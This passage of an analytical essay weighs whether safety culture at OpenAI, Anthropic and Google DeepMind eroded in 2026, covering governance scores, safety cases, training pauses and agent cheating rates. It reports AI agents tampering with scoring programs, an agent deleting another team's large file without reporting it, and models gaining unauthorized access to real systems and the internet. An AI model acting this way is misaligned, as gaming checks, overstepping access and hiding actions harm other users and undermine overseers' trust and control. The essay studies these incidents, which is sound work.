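OpenAI's leadership can override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews models' risks, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The institute also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without executives' agreement. Stelling and colleagues found a similar gap across the industry. The median company scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and Anthropic, which scored 75 percent, was the only one to describe something like a risk officer in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for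 involving internal auditors.

Safety staff may never have had much authority at the labs, so this evidence does not show that they once had more. The index grades for governance, which give a rough trend, fell at OpenAI and rose at Anthropic.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on November 18, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and it has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The new review appears to fix a weakness that the institute pointed out in July, when it urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before broad use began.

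A safety case requires the team that wants to launch a model to show that it is safe enough, whereas without one, an engineer who is worried about the launch has to show that the model is dangerous. This strengthens safety staff if reviewers can reject a weak argument, but if executives can approve the model anyway, the safety case only adds paperwork. OpenAI also built a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For safety culture, that speed matters less than who may give the order and what happens to their career after a false alarm.

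The prediction about authority fits OpenAI's record up to the summer better than Anthropic's, though OpenAI's November rules may have restored some of the lost authority. The prediction is also hard to test because neither lab publishes a consistent count of its safety staff.

### Whether hybrids behave like their rivals

Google DeepMind is an ordinary subsidiary, which makes it the obvious comparison for testing convergence. Its overall index score fell from 2.08 to 2.01 between the two editions, while Anthropic's went from 2.67 to 2.66. The gap therefore grew slightly, from 0.59 to 0.65 points. Convergence should have narrowed the gap, although half a year is a short time.

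The companies' specific policies do look more alike than they did. All three had given up some of their commitment to pause. All three had also banned military uses of their models, and each gradually reversed its ban between 2024 and 2026, as did Meta. Nearly simultaneous changes at companies with such different legal structures suggest that competition, or something else they have in common, matters more than structure. Meta, which has no hybrid structure, rose from sixth place to fourth, so the gap between hybrid and ordinary companies narrowed partly because an ordinary one improved.

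Labs can also be compared by how their models behave. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tests how often AI agents cheat, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

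Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models in 25 such scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company.

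Legal form is a poor explanation for these results, even though OpenAI and Anthropic, the two hybrids, took the seven best places. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, nearly eight times the rate for Neon, another Google model. All three were developed under the same legal form and presumably in much the same culture. Between the two hybrids, OpenAI did better, although it has had far more public conflict with its safety staff.

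A model's behavior is only an indirect sign of how its makers behave. Models learn to cheat when training rewards it, so careful engineers can reduce cheating by looking for loopholes in the training tasks. But how much a model cheats also depends on its size, how new it is, the training methods and how much the lab spent. A lab with timid staff could still have a model that doesn't cheat because a large customer complained. Very careful staff could decide not to release a model that cheats, and the public would never see that decision.

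Small offenses are still worth taking seriously. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that such a model may behave worse when more is at stake. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. OpenAI's low rate in December may partly reflect what the company learned from the Hugging Face break-in, when its agents were looking for answers to a security test.

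Businesses also use results like these to decide which models to buy. Because customers measure and pay for low cheating rates, this is the kind of precaution that should survive commercialization best. Low rates are therefore little evidence of whether labs maintain precautions that customers don't measure or pay for.

### Whether Anthropic's early habits lasted

Anthropic is the natural test of how early hiring affects safety culture, because its founders had left OpenAI over safety and recruited people who shared their concerns. The index gives it the highest overall grade and ranks it first in five of six areas. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with hiring for and building a "relatively strong" safety culture but still considers it inadequate. His view carries some weight because he follows the labs closely and often criticizes Anthropic, though he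 is judging from outside.

Despite its early emphasis on safety, Anthropic walked back its pause commitment and took on military work that the index panel called questionable. Any influence from the first employees seems to have lasted better in testing, publication and governance than in decisions where a rival might have gained an advantage. The reason may be that staff habits shape everyday work but matter less than competition in the largest choices.

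Much of Anthropic's lead in the index could also come from its willingness to publish, since the experts relied mainly on public material and a survey of the companies. One company cannot establish a pattern, and OpenAI also recruited idealistic researchers in its early years but has lower grades. The comparison of the two Bolivian lenders left the same uncertainty.

### The pauses of 2026 and Anthropic's delay

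The labs stopped work more often in the second half of 2026, although a simple account of mission drift predicts that they would become steadily less willing to stop. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards good results, for two weeks in August. From September 20 to October 1, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Its training now runs without live internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online.

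On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

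If drift means testing, delaying and disclosing less than before, these decisions are evidence against drift. A purely commercial company could have kept training and hoped nothing would go wrong.

Anthropic's six-week delay may not have improved safety much, though. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, presents model estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The rest of the company's research continues during the delay, so pretraining can use whatever the researchers discover before it starts.

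A less dramatic promise might have a larger effect. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the wait applied throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Waits of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests as a legal requirement, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the one for the pretraining delay is slightly too low. He also favors a much longer pause than any lab has offered, so his standard for a sufficient delay is high.

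What Anthropic gave up by pausing matters as much for judging its culture as how much the pause helped the world. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic gave up a real commercial advantage to delay the danger slightly. One reader of StanislavKrym's post questioned whether it gave up anything, since a lab that had just finished pretraining might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. Evaluators inside the company could settle this by checking whether the training schedule had changed.

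A third commenter pointed out that, according to the essay, Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety work. That would shift workforce composition in the opposite direction from dilution, and the shift would probably outlast a six-week delay. Its effect depends on how many people moved and whether they stay once the next model is ready.

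Chief executives announced these decisions, so the decisions are evidence about leaders' priorities. Safety culture also requires that an ordinary engineer can delay a launch when no leader has asked for caution. The public accounts don't show who first raised a concern before any of the pauses, or whether a manager had ignored an earlier concern.

### Other explanations for the same record

Public pressure grew over the same months. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic announced the delay less than two weeks after its stock market debut, when the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and calls for new restrictions were growing. On the same day, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on superintelligence. A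 lab that expects strict laws has a reason to look responsible, whatever its staff believe. But pressure does not fully explain the timing, because OpenAI's pauses came before the election and followed problems with particular models.

Incidents are a better explanation for OpenAI's decisions, and possibly for Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* uses the Hugging Face break-in to argue for stronger standards across the industry. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which the company's models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models could reach the internet because an outside contractor's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to finish a task. Amodei writes that the delay Anthropic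 announced three months later was not a response to any one incident. That may be true, but after that summer the company had plenty of reasons to want better security.

Regulation can explain why labs published fuller frameworks while promising less. California fines large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, and the European Union's code of practice requires signatories to have one. Both rules encourage companies to publish frameworks, but the California fine also gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove any firm promise the company might break, even if nobody's values have changed. The fine is tiny for a company like Anthropic, which earned $1 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026, but a public finding that a lab had broken its own safety rules would do far more damage. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities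 grow* (2026) points out that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had built a lasting replacement.

Rising capability may explain the most. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's existing rules required stronger safeguards at that level.

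A lab that is becoming less careful can still pause more often if its models are becoming more dangerous, so an outsider who counts pauses might wrongly conclude that it has become more careful. For example, a lab's tests might reveal a serious danger twice in one year and 12 times in the next. If the lab stops work in half of these cases the first year and a third of them the second, it pauses once in the first year and four times in the second.

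Pledges also become harder to keep as models become more capable. A lab that pledged to pause at some distant danger level gave up nothing at the time. As models approached that level, keeping the pledge would have required a sacrifice, and the labs weakened it. The same people with the same values might have done this. If so, the labs were no more committed when they made the pledges than they are now, and the weakened pledges are poor evidence that their commitment has fallen.

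These explanations predict different patterns. If public pressure were the main cause, labs should act at about the same time and relax when attention fades. If capability were the cause, the lab with the most dangerous model should act first, wherever its staff come from. If culture were the cause, labs should differ in how they respond to similar dangers, including minor ones that never reach the news. In the public record of 2026, two labs paused within four months of each other. Both had had incidents, and their models had similar capabilities, so the record cannot be used to distinguish between the three explanations.

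January may provide a better test. Lotz reports that Anthropic is prepared to postpone pretraining further if necessary. If its security and alignment work runs late, the company will have to choose between meeting its new standard and keeping to its schedule, with public shareholders watching and OpenAI still training.
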